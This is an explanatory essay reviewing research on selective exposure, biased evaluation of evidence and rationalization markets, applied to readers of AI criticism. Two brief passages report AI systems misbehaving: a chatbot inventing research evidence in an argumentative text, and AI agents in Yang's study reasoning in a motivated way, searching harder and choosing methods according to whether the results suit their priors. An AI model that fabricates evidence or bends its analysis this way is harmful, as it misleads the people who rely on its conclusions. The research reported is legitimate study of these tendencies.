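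### How researchers measure selective exposure

The usual method is a choice experiment, which *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes. Participants state an opinion and then choose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, half supporting their view and half opposing it. People who choose more supporting items than opposing ones show selective exposure. In a 1961 experiment, for example, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more in a child's development, then overwhelmingly chose to hear the speech that agreed with them. Because researchers control the list, they know that both sides were equally easy to reach. But participants have to choose something, whereas at home they could ignore the subject.

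Browsing records show how often people ignore AI commentary they disagree with. Volunteers install software that logs the pages they visit, and researchers compare the log with the volunteers' survey answers. The log shows what people opened but often not why. Someone may open a critical article about AI because they were looking for one, because a friend sent it or because a search engine ranked it first.

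Researchers can also map who follows or reposts whom on a social network. Such a map can cover thousands of people, and following an account is a deliberate choice, but people don't always agree with the accounts they follow.

### A moderate preference that depends on circumstances

Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies from 67 research reports, with just under 8,000 participants. The average effect size (d) was 0.36 in favour of agreeable material, where 0 would mean no preference. For a choice between two sides, they calculated d by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the agreeable side by 1.81, so 0.36 means odds of about 1.92 to 1, the figure given in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the review, told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side "one out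 of three times, or close to that". Someone who dislikes AI and behaves like the average participant would read about one favourable article on it for every two critical ones.

The preference varied widely with the circumstances, and in one case it reversed:

| Circumstance | Effect size (d) | Comparison | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue touches people's lasting values | 0.51 | It does not | 0.24 |
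| People are closed-minded | 0.69 | They are open-minded | 0.11 |
| People have little confidence in their view | 0.45 | They have a lot | 0.23 |
| People have just read neither side, or both equally | 0.38 | They have just read support for their view | 0.16 |
| The agreeable material comes from experts | 0.41 | It comes from novices | 0.00 |
| Both sides are equally useful for a task | 0.38 | The opposing side is more useful | −0.39 |

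Some of these averages rest on little data. Of the 300 groups of participants in the review, only six were specifically open-minded and six closed-minded.

These results suggest that the preference for like-minded commentary will be stronger in some AI critics than in others. An illustrator who thinks image generators insult human art holds a view tied to lasting values, and is likely to be more selective than someone who just finds chatbots unreliable. Confidence makes people less selective. A programmer who is sure that coding agents are overrated can read an enthusiastic review without feeling threatened, while one who is less sure may prefer to avoid it.

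People can choose commentary they disagree with because it is useful. In some of the studies, people who expected to debate chose more of the opposing side's material because they needed to know what they would have to answer. An investor deciding whether to sell shares in a chip maker has a similar reason to read arguments on both sides, as does someone who regularly argues about AI online.

Much of the research is old and artificial. Half of it dates from 1981 or earlier, 84% of the groups consisted of university students, and 86% took part in a laboratory. The most common list gave participants two articles on each side to choose from, without like counts or a scrolling feed.

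### Rank and popularity also attract clicks

A more recent experiment includes some of what those lists left out. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 370 Americans to pick one article from a list of ten on each of four subjects: climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. Each list included articles labelled left, centre and right, all about the same event and in random order. In the second round, each article also showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares.

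They then modelled each choice by giving every article a score:

score = a + b × (10 − rank) + c × ln(likes)

Here a depends on the political positions of the reader and the article, and b and c measure the effects of a higher place on the list and of more likes. The chance that a reader clicks on an article is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all ten articles. Fitting the model to the clicks estimates how much each influence matters when the others stay the same.

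Political position, rank, and like and share counts all mattered overall, but like and share counts predicted clicks best. Articles with the fewest likes received 7.2% of clicks, and those with the most received 21%. The article at the bottom of the list received 7.8%, and the one at the top received 17.8%. On immigration, adding political position did not significantly improve the model.

This makes the size of a critic's readership a poor measure of selective exposure. An essay calling AI a fraud may first attract people who agree with it, and its like count may then attract people with no strong opinion. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers widened the gap between high and low counts to make it easier to notice. Its participants were also paid volunteers, who had less reason to care what they read than people choosing for themselves.

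### Most people read little political news

Outside experiments, many people read neither side. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, analysed three months of browsing by more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and the US. The share of website visits that went to news ranged from 0.8% in the US to 2.7% in Spain. In every country, at least half of the participants never spent more than two minutes on a single political article.

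Earlier browsing studies had found that most people who read news online use a mixture of sources, and that partisan outlets make up only a small part of their reading. Mangold and colleagues think those studies underestimated how selective people are. Many counted a three-second visit as reading, and most did not separate politics from sport and weather, where liberals and conservatives have little reason to choose differently. When Mangold and colleagues looked only at political articles and longer visits, they found more separation, especially in the US, where outlets from one ideological camp (left, centre or right) supplied more than 90% of the average person's political reading.

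Both patterns probably apply to AI. Most people who tell a pollster that AI is bad for society may never read an essay about it, while the few who read such essays regularly may be quite selective. Readers may also be more selective about articles on data centres or job losses, which are close to politics, than about chatbot reviews, which resemble non-political news. As Democrats and Republicans come to differ more about AI, readers may start choosing AI articles the way they choose political ones.

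The study's software ran only on computers, so it missed reading on phones, and the participants were not a random sample. The data also date from 2019, before chatbots were widely used.

### Does the reader choose, or does the algorithm?

People who read only one side of an issue may not have chosen to. Search engines and social media feeds select what to show people partly based on their past behavior. A browsing log can look the same whether readers picked agreeable material themselves (self-selection) or software picked it for them (algorithmic selection).

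To tell the two apart, researchers need to know both what people saw and what they opened. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to*, measured both for Google Search during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages Google showed them. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers opened and which other sites they visited.

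They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat at each stage:

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
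| Opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two sides much the same news, and they differed more in what they opened. Even the largest gap is modest on a scale two points wide, about the distance between Salon and Jacobin, both left-wing. Much of the small difference in what Google showed people disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, other personal characteristics and search terms. But people also choose their search terms, and someone who types "AI bubble" will get different results from someone who types "best AI tools".

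The table only partly separates people's choices from the effects of software. Visits "by any route" include links that people found on social media, where another algorithm had already selected what they saw. The middle row is better evidence of choice because the researchers knew which results Google had shown. In that row, after allowing for search terms, strong Republicans opened more right-leaning sites than independents did, but strong Democrats did not clearly differ from independents.

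Search engines may even make news sites' audiences more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how widely each site's visitors were spread on a political scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 2.92 among visitors who arrived without Google and 3.59 among those who came through it.

All these browsing studies score whole outlets, so they can't show which articles about AI people choose within an outlet. A newspaper may publish both enthusiastic and hostile columns about AI, and a reader could read only the ones they agree with. Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting*, looked for this kind of choice in climate news shared on Finnish Twitter between 2015 and 2023. They found some evidence that political blocs increasingly posted different articles from the same outlets.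 But people may also read articles that they would never share publicly.

### Separate AI communities on Reddit

The largest body of evidence on AI comes from Reddit, whose communities, called subreddits, each have their own moderators. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, dating from the day of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

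The researchers started with 74 candidate communities and read each one's name, description and 20 random posts. They kept a community as "polarized" if it existed to support, oppose or debate AI. If the name and description left this unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about the conflict over AI. They also used the posts to decide which side each community was on. They ended up with 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI and two mixed. For comparison, they added four large communities for general discussion of AI, such as r/ChatGPT.

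The polarized communities grew from 124 posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, excluding deleted and very short posts. The largest anti-AI community, r/antiai, had its first post in March 2025 and received 47,035 posts over the next 15 months. That March, OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate Studio Ghibli films, and posts in the polarized communities rose by 141%.

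People who posted about the conflict mostly did so among their own side. About 90% of the posts in polarized communities were in one-sided ones, although r/aiwars was open to both sides for debate. But the four general communities had more than four times as many posts as all 21 polarized ones together, so most people discussing AI on Reddit had evidently not moved to communities where everyone agreed with them.

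The polarized communities were also far more hostile. A language model labelled 30.0% of their posts as toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive a reader out of the discussion. In a sample that people had also labelled, about a quarter of the posts the model labelled toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic posts. Errors of that size could change the exact rates but could hardly explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

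The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI ones, but it varied so much from one community to the next that this difference may be due to chance.

Much of the hostility was directed at people more than at AI systems. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it, though these posts came mainly from the three largest communities. Smaller anti-AI communities had other targets. In r/clankers, named after an insult for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked the systems. In the general communities, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. Many members of the large anti-AI communities may therefore be attracted as much by the company of people who dislike the same opponents as by any argument about AI.

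### Why separate communities don't prove self-selection

Self-selection would produce separate communities. Nobody has to visit r/antiai, and people can tell from its name what they will find there. Those who keep posting there have presumably chosen it over the community for debate.

But other things could also separate the two sides:

- **Exclusion.** Zhang and colleagues found that in 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI community were banning AI's supporters by hand while the bots that usually did so were out of action. Hostility can have the same effect without a ban.
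- **Persuasion.** Some people may arrive with mild doubts and become opponents by reading what other members post.
- **Recommendation.** Reddit suggests communities to its users, so an algorithm may have brought some members there.
- **Other interests.** An illustrator may join a forum to talk about drawing and find that everyone there detests AI. Hart and colleagues describe an older review, from 1965, which called this de facto selective exposure: people are surrounded by agreeable opinions without having looked for them.

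People who join a one-sided community also don't necessarily avoid the other side. Members who attack AI's supporters have usually read something those supporters wrote, and one anti-AI community, r/ShitAIBrosSay, is named after what supporters say. These members resemble the people in Hutmacher and colleagues' review who seek out hostile material to monitor it. Post counts leave out people who read without posting. There may be many more of them, perhaps reading communities on both sides.

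To show self-selection, researchers would need to know what members thought of AI before they joined, which other communities they read, and how they found this one.

### Follow networks on Bluesky

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) mapped who follows whom among people interested in AI on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They found these people through starter packs, lists of accounts that one user puts together for others to follow. They sorted the packs by name and description into six groups: 588 anti-AI activists, 349 pro-AI activists, 2,398 artists who reject AI, 277 artists who use it, 1,826 researchers and engineers, and 1,322 accounts from packs with no particular stance.

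Each group was closely knit. The activists against AI averaged about 35 follow links within their own group. The groups also shared few members. Between 84% and 90% of each activist group appeared in no other group, and only 3.9% of the activists against AI were also in the research group.

Some of that separation comes from the method, because the researchers had sorted the packs by their stance on AI. Being on someone's list also doesn't show what a person chooses to read. A better test would compare how many critics follow advocates with how many would if people followed accounts at random.

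Huynh and colleagues found that critics do pay attention to AI news. They tracked posts about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose success led to a sharp fall in AI-related shares on 27 January 2025. They modelled posting as an infection that an account could catch either from outside news or from accounts it followed. Critics and advocates reacted almost equally to the outside news, at about 110 times their ordinary rate.

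The advocates then kept one another talking for longer. To measure this, the researchers divided the rate at which posting spread along each follow link by the rate at which people stopped posting, then multiplied the result by a measure of how densely the group was connected. When this reproduction number is above 1, a subject can spread through the group without more outside news. It peaked at 1.81 among advocates and 1.08 among critics.

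Over two months, 19.8% of the advocates and 16.0% of the critics posted about DeepSeek, but only 1.2% of the artists who reject AI did. Many people who object to AI may have little interest in news about it. The critics' attention is also hard to interpret as openness to the other side, because people who think AI companies are overvalued may have welcomed a story in which Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its value in a day.

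*Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of the platform, found little division over AI. The researchers collected activity from December 2024 to May 2025 and used a language model to judge each user's position from up to ten posts. Of almost 170,000 users who discussed AI, the model classed 72% as neutral, 27% as on one side and 2% as on the other. The larger side was probably critical of AI, since the researchers' list of common subjects includes "AI Concerns and Backlash" but no similar entry for enthusiasm. On a measure of how far users repost only their own side, AI scored 0.59, compared with 0.95 for the Israel–Palestine conflict.

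The result changed when the researchers ignored opinions and grouped people only by whose posts they shared. The AI discussion then split into two groups with a separation score of 0.94, the highest average for any subject in the study. But most people in both groups were neutral (93% in one and 70% in the other), so the split was not between critics and enthusiasts. One group may be mostly people who share AI news for work.

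The 72% figure is probably too high, because the model often labelled people neutral when they had posted only headlines, and choosing which headlines to post can express an opinion. The researchers also checked its labels only in small samples. Even so, the two Bluesky studies are consistent. Huynh and colleagues looked for activists and found fewer than a thousand, while Salloum and colleagues looked at everyone who joined the discussion and found that most had taken no side.

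People can also self-select by choosing a platform. Salloum and colleagues suggest that people with different politics may be moving to different networks. If so, a critic on Bluesky would have a sympathetic audience even before users chose whom to follow.

### The missing experiment

None of this shows whether people would choose a favourable or a critical article about AI if offered both. In the nearest experiment, *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection*, 2,011 Americans judged news stories from different sources. They were as reluctant to read a story attributed to AI as one from a source on the opposing political side, whatever they already thought of AI. The experiment tested how people respond to AI as an author, so people who avoid news written by AI may still enjoy a journalist's article praising it.

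An experiment on AI articles would have to separate agreement from a taste for bad news. Andersen and Shehata (2025), in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, note that people tend to prefer negative news to positive, as well as news that fits their beliefs. Critical articles about AI are mostly negative, so even people who like AI might click on them. Researchers could deal with this by varying the mood of an article separately from its verdict on the technology, with headlines such as these:

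| | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI works well** | AI tutor helps struggling pupils catch up | AI does legal research so well that firms stop hiring |
| **AI works badly** | Publisher rehires its writers after chatbots disappoint | Hospital staff work late to correct AI's mistakes |

People who choose articles they agree with would stay in one row. A capability sceptic, for example, would pick articles in which AI works badly, whether the news was cheerful or gloomy. If people choose by mood instead, they would stay in one column, and someone who prefers gloomy articles might read one day that AI is useless and the next that it is unstoppable. This second pattern would be direct evidence for Cowen's mood affiliation.

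The researchers should ask for opinions of AI several weeks beforehand, among questions on other subjects, so that participants don't feel they have to choose articles that match their answers. They should ask separately whether people think AI works and whether they want it to. They should randomize the articles' order and like counts, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did in their experiment. In that experiment, the estimates improved little after about 600 choices. The list should also include articles on other subjects, since many people would rather not read about AI. The researchers should also record how long participants spend on each page.

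Researchers could tell half of the participants at the start that they will later have to decide whether to spend their own money on an AI tool. If usefulness matters as much as Hart and colleagues found, those participants should read more commentary they disagree with than the other half.

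## Do prior views change how people judge evidence about AI?

People also come across arguments about AI that they didn't choose to read. Psychologists have studied for almost fifty years, mostly using political topics, whether people judge arguments by how far they already agree with them. They have found that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views, but that people's views usually still shift slightly towards evidence they rate badly.

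### The death penalty experiment

In the best-known experiment, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the design. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half on each side. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared states with and without the penalty, and the other compared murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

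The students first saw only a study's result, and then its method and some criticisms of it. They rated each study on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Average rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

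Both sides preferred the study that agreed with them, but the opponents rated that study close to zero and the other one much lower. A critic of AI could therefore benefit from readers' bias even if those readers aren't especially lenient toward the critic, as long as they judge the critic's rivals more harshly.

After reading all the evidence, students who supported the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and those who opposed it reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Many people took this as proof that mixed evidence pushes those who disagree further apart.

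Earlier in the experiment, when supporters had seen only the result of the study that found no deterrence, they reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty. But after they read about the study's method and the criticisms of it, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. The criticisms may have given them grounds to dismiss the study.

### Do people become more convinced by opposing evidence?

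A backfire effect, or backlash, occurs when evidence against a view makes people hold it more strongly. If it were common, favourable reports about AI would often make opponents more opposed to it, and perhaps draw them towards its critics.

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar results. Supporters rated the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher for quality, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Both groups again said they had become more convinced. But Guess and Coppock argue that the design can't show that the evidence caused this.

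Whether a study finds that mixed evidence polarizes people may depend on how it measures changes of opinion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization when people reported how their own views on the death penalty had changed. Other researchers have asked for opinions before and after the evidence and calculated the difference, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of those replications found polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

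The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since everyone read the same two studies. The 118 people in the replication were part of a larger experiment that randomly gave participants different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. In that comparison, people's beliefs moved towards the evidence. Each study finding no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study finding deterrence raised liberals' belief by 0.3 points.

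Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. They looked for backlash among people with extreme views, among people who cared a lot about the issue, and within each party. They found one weak sign of it, among people who cared little about gun control. With so many comparisons, chance could easily have produced it.

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues more broadly that when people with opposed views see the same information, they usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat tax of 14.5%, and others read nothing. On a seven-point scale, Republicans supported the idea more than Democrats did, by over a point among about 1,000 online workers and by about 2.5 points among policy professionals. In both samples, the article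 raised support in both parties by between half a point and a full point, leaving the gap between them about the same size.

Such effects are small, typically about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days. Some researchers, including Nyhan and Reifler in 2010, have reported backfire, but Coppock cites several later studies, one led by Nyhan, as evidence that it is rare.

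Coppock also disputes one conclusion Taber and Lodge drew from their experiments on gun control and affirmative action. They reported that people's opinions became more extreme after they had access to balanced information. But the participants chose what to read, and mostly chose their own side, so each person may have moved towards the arguments they read. The same could happen with AI. Someone who subscribes only to newsletters hostile to AI could grow more hostile every month, even if they respond to each article as anyone else would.

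These findings show that people can dislike an argument and still be swayed by it. For example, a designer may call an enthusiastic article about image generators shallow and still finish it slightly more impressed by the technology. A critic's popularity may depend more on how readers rate the writing than on whether it changes their minds, because people subscribe to writing they think is good and recommend it to friends.

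Coppock makes an exception for cues about which groups support an idea. People may turn against a policy when they learn that a group they despise favours it. If a reader detests technology billionaires, a billionaire's praise for AI could lower the reader's opinion of AI, even though the same argument from a nurse would raise it.

### Experiments that involve AI

Two studies from 2025 tested whether people's views of AI affect how they judge its work, which is different from how they judge commentary about AI.

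In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked students in China to rate the logic of two texts about why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. A chatbot made by the technology company Baidu wrote one, and a student wrote the other. The texts were unlabelled, but about nine in ten participants correctly guessed which one the chatbot wrote. In the first part of the study, 129 students scored each text out of five and explained their scores. The human text scored higher on average, and participants missed faults in whichever text they preferred. Some who preferred the chatbot's text praised its research evidence, which the chatbot had invented.

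The second part used 204 valid responses from another group, who also answered 23 questions about AI writing. Cun and colleagues grouped the answers into five scores and tested which ones predicted a preference for one text over the other. Students' opinions of AI's logic were the clearest predictor, and their opinions of its efficiency were a weaker one. Their general attitude to AI writing, which included whether they planned to use it more, had no clear effect.

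This is weak evidence that prior views change ratings. The students seem to have answered the questions about AI after they rated the texts, so the texts could have shaped their opinions. The direction of the link is also unclear. Cun and colleagues conclude that people who think well of AI's logic overrate its writing, but in their table of averages, as labelled, students who preferred the chatbot's text thought less of AI's logic than the others did.

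The other study has a much stronger design. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans about organised public discussions of political issues. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running one, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in taking part and judged the quality of the process.

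Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and judgments of quality by 0.29 points, compared with overall averages of 3.95 and 4.16. These drops depended on what people already thought of AI. They grew by 0.13 points for interest and 0.14 for quality with each extra point on a scale of how risky people considered AI, and shrank by 0.07 and 0.10 with each extra point on a scale of its benefits.

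Based on these figures, someone who rates AI's risk two points above the average would lose 0.56 points of interest on learning that AI would do a task, while an otherwise similar person who rates it two points below would lose only 0.04. Views about technology in general made no detectable difference, so the reaction seems specific to AI.

The researchers assigned the AI label at random, so the label must have caused the average penalty. But they did not assign people's views of AI, and people who see more risk in it may differ in other ways. Their reaction may also be sensible, since a person who thinks AI makes dangerous mistakes has a good reason to avoid a meeting that AI runs.

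Prior views plausibly affect judgments of AI commentary at least as much. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI health advice, draws on Nickerson's review to list four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the original belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal motive. Arguments about AI often meet several of them. For example, if programmers in a trial finish sooner but make more mistakes, either side can cite the result as support. A translator who has told everyone that AI is a fad is committed to that view and could lose work if it is wrong.

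### Why it can be rational to trust a source that agrees with you

People often can't check whether a source is reliable, so they judge it partly by whether its claims seem true. Someone who is confident that Paris is the capital of France will think less of an encyclopedia that says the capital is Lyon. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro built an economic model of the news business on this fact. The readers in the model follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new information, and think more highly of a source when its reports match what they expected.

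Suppose a reader is 80% sure that AI is overhyped and thinks there is a 50% chance that a newsletter is good. A good newsletter is right 90% of the time, and a poor one 50% of the time. The newsletter then reports that AI is overhyped.

From this reader's point of view, a good newsletter could have reported this in two ways. AI could be overhyped and the newsletter right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Or AI could not be overhyped and the newsletter wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The total is 0.74. For a poor newsletter, the probability is 0.50. Since the reader thought the newsletter was equally likely to be good or poor, the chance that it is good becomes:

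0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

If the newsletter had reported the opposite, the probability of that report would have been 0.26 from a good newsletter and 0.50 from a poor one. The chance that the newsletter is good would then have fallen to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

The same method shows what happens to the reader's belief about AI. The table adds a second reader, who starts out only 20% sure that AI is overhyped:

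| Reader's starting belief that AI is overhyped | Newsletter's report | Trust in the newsletter, starting from 50% | New belief that AI is overhyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Overhyped | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | Not overhyped | 34% | 63% |
| 20% | Overhyped | 34% | 37% |
| 20% | Not overhyped | 60% | 10% |

The two readers judge the same report in opposite ways, but both move towards what it claims. The same pattern appeared in the death penalty experiments, and it can happen even if neither reader wants to be proved right.

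Trust can keep growing without anyone checking a fact. If the newsletter publishes a second article calling AI overhyped, the first reader's trust rises to about 72%, assuming the article is based on new evidence. If it only repeats the first article's argument, the reader's trust should not rise.

This way of judging sources gives publishers a reason to slant their reports. A newsletter whose readers are 80% sure that AI is overhyped will seem more reliable if it agrees with them, even when its writer has found evidence against their view. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this slant can arise even if readers don't care whether their beliefs are confirmed. It can still leave everyone worse off, because readers learn less than they would from honest reports.

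Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where readers get independent evidence of the truth. In the example, if the first reader learned for certain that AI was not overhyped, their trust in a newsletter that had called it overhyped would fall to about 17%. Readers can quickly get such evidence about whether a chatbot can do a task by asking it to, but they may have to wait years to learn whether AI companies will repay their investors.

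### How to tell motivated reasoning from ordinary updating

A high rating for an article critical of AI does not show whether the reader wants AI to fail or only expects it to. Even extreme ratings can come from a reader's assumptions alone, without any wish for a particular answer. Coppock imagines climate change deniers who badly misjudge the research, assuming that only 5% of studies are good and that a good one would almost certainly support them. By Bayes' rule, they would give a study concluding that climate change is a hoax a 51% chance of being good, and a study concluding that it is real a 0.05% chance.

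A backfire effect, in which evidence against a view strengthens it, wouldn't prove that people are reasoning irrationally either. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landings can follow Bayes' rule and still treat film of a rocket launch as further proof of the hoax.

Some researchers compare people's beliefs after seeing evidence with what Bayes' rule would predict. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to that prediction on political subjects. This is evidence against the idea that clever people are more biased because they are better at defending their side.

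It may also help to study how people reach a conclusion, as Yang (2026) did with AI systems in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*. Yang gave the systems identical medical data and changed only the exposure named in the label. The systems were more likely to conclude that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol than when it was labelled a COVID-19 vaccine, which fits their prior beliefs. Yang then looked for two signs of motivated reasoning: searching harder when the evidence was unwelcome, and choosing a method based on whether its result was welcome. Yang found some evidence of both in the medical task.

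Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer attacking arguments they disagree with. But Coppock points out that anyone who thinks an argument is weak will find more in it to criticise, so a change in a reader's standards is better evidence of bias. If a reader accepts a survey of 500 companies when it finds that AI saves no money, but calls 500 too few when a similar survey finds large savings, the result has changed how large a sample they require.

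Another method removes the effect of prior beliefs. A researcher asks each reader to estimate a figure, such as an AI company's revenue next year, choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then reports that the figure is higher or lower than that estimate. Someone reasoning only from their prior beliefs would have no reason to trust one report more than the other. If readers who want AI to fail find "lower" more believable, their wishes are probably affecting their judgment. Economists have used this method on subjects such as immigration and climate change, and found evidence of motivated reasoning.

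The most direct test of motivated reasoning would change people's motives. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that this is necessary and that nobody has yet done it cleanly. For AI, researchers could randomly promise half the participants a payment if AI companies' shares rise over the next year, and the other half a payment if they fall. Everyone would then rate the same article about an AI bubble. Because the payments were assigned at random, the two groups should have the same prior beliefs on average, and any consistent difference in their ratings would come from the payment. A small payment may be too weak to have much effect, though, so finding no difference would not rule out motivated reasoning in people who fear for their jobs.

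## How do critics win readers by supplying arguments?

People who want to believe something can usually find someone who will argue for it. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) explains this as a rationalization market, in which people compete for money or status by justifying what others want to believe. If AI commentary works this way, critics win readers by giving people who dislike AI better reasons for their view than they could have found themselves.

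### How a rationalization market works

Williams starts from the fact that a belief can benefit a person whether or not it is true. A worried translator may sleep better believing that the AI industry will soon collapse, and sharing the belief may please the translator's friends. Being wrong harms the believer, but often only a little. Most people have no say in whether OpenAI makes a profit, so unlike shareholders, they lose little if they misjudge its finances.

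But people can't just decide to believe what suits them. As Williams notes, no amount of money could make someone believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to show a belief is true, a requirement he calls the rationalization constraint. Kunda made a similar point about motivated reasoning in 1990. Williams conjectures that the constraint exists because people have to defend their beliefs to others.

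A person who wants to deny having a drug problem usually has to come up with their own excuses. But when thousands of people want to believe the same thing, they can all use one writer's argument, and most of them then leave coming up with arguments to specialists.

Writers who specialize in supplying arguments compete for subscriptions, attention and admiration. Readers can't tell how good an argument is until they have read it, so they look for writers known for good ones. Starting a blog costs almost nothing, so new writers join when demand grows, which Williams thinks happens when a cherished belief comes under attack. An impressive new AI model should therefore increase demand for articles explaining why it is less impressive than it looks.

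None of this requires dishonesty. The writers may believe every word, and the readers think they are getting impartial information.

Readers may prefer sources that agree with them even if they don't want any particular answer, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model of the news business. Williams therefore looks for signs that people want some of their political beliefs to be true. American partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side. Many Republican voters changed their minds about trade under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to oppose the Democrats. When partisans accept a fact-checker's correction of a story that favoured their party, they don't support the party any less.

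Researchers could look for the same signs in people who dislike AI. If a reader gives up an argument against AI after a correction but stays just as hostile and looks for another, the reader probably wants to believe the conclusion. If the hostility fades, the argument was partly causing it. Williams calls his account speculative, and his examples come from politics.

### Reasons can be true and still mislead

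Critics can supply reasons by selecting accurate facts, which is safer than making false claims. Readers can't justify anything with a claim they know is false, and a less obvious falsehood works only on readers who distrust the people who would correct it. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with mostly Democratic readers give more space to Republican politicians' scandals than newspapers with mostly Republican readers do, and vice versa. In a shorter essay, Williams compares the best suppliers of reasons to defence lawyers, who can't ignore the facts but present them in the client's favour.

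Suppose 100 companies try a chatbot and 60 save money. A newsletter could accurately describe each of the 40 that didn't, and leave its readers believing that chatbots usually fail.

Critics may also find out things that nobody else has reported. *2025 a retrospective*, from Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, lists two exclusive reports on AI companies' costs. One covered what Anthropic and the coding company Cursor spent on Amazon's cloud services. The other covered what OpenAI spent on running its models, and the Financial Times followed it up. Such figures are useful to investors with no grudge against AI, so some of Zitron's readers may come for the reporting.

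### Newspapers lean towards their readers

The best evidence that commercial media give people the slant they want comes from American daily newspapers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured each paper's slant by how closely its language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. One phrase that indicated slant was "personal accounts", used for a plan to privatise part of Social Security, the public pension system (Marginal Revolution, *Is “media bias” just good business?*, 2006). Gentzkow and Shapiro measured readers' politics by campaign donations from the zip codes each paper served. They then estimated how slant affected demand, worked out which slant would have earned each paper the most, and compared it with the paper's actual slant.

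Readers preferred like-minded news, and newspapers responded strongly to that preference. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, while who owned the paper accounted for far less. After allowing for geography and readers' preferences, the researchers found no evidence that two papers with the same owner were more similar in slant than two chosen at random.

Most of the variation therefore has other causes, including errors in measuring slant. Newsletters also differ from city newspapers, which have to sell to the people who live nearby. A newsletter writer can hold the same opinion for years and wait for people who share it to subscribe.

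Williams describes an economic model, published by Mullainathan and Shleifer in 2005, that may help to explain why strong opinions do well in such a market. Readers hold different positions on a line from left to right, and they like a newspaper less the further its slant is from their own position. Each newspaper chooses its position on the line. For AI, the line could run from "AI is worthless" to "AI is wonderful". If most outlets are near the middle, a writer who moves to an empty end can win all the readers there.

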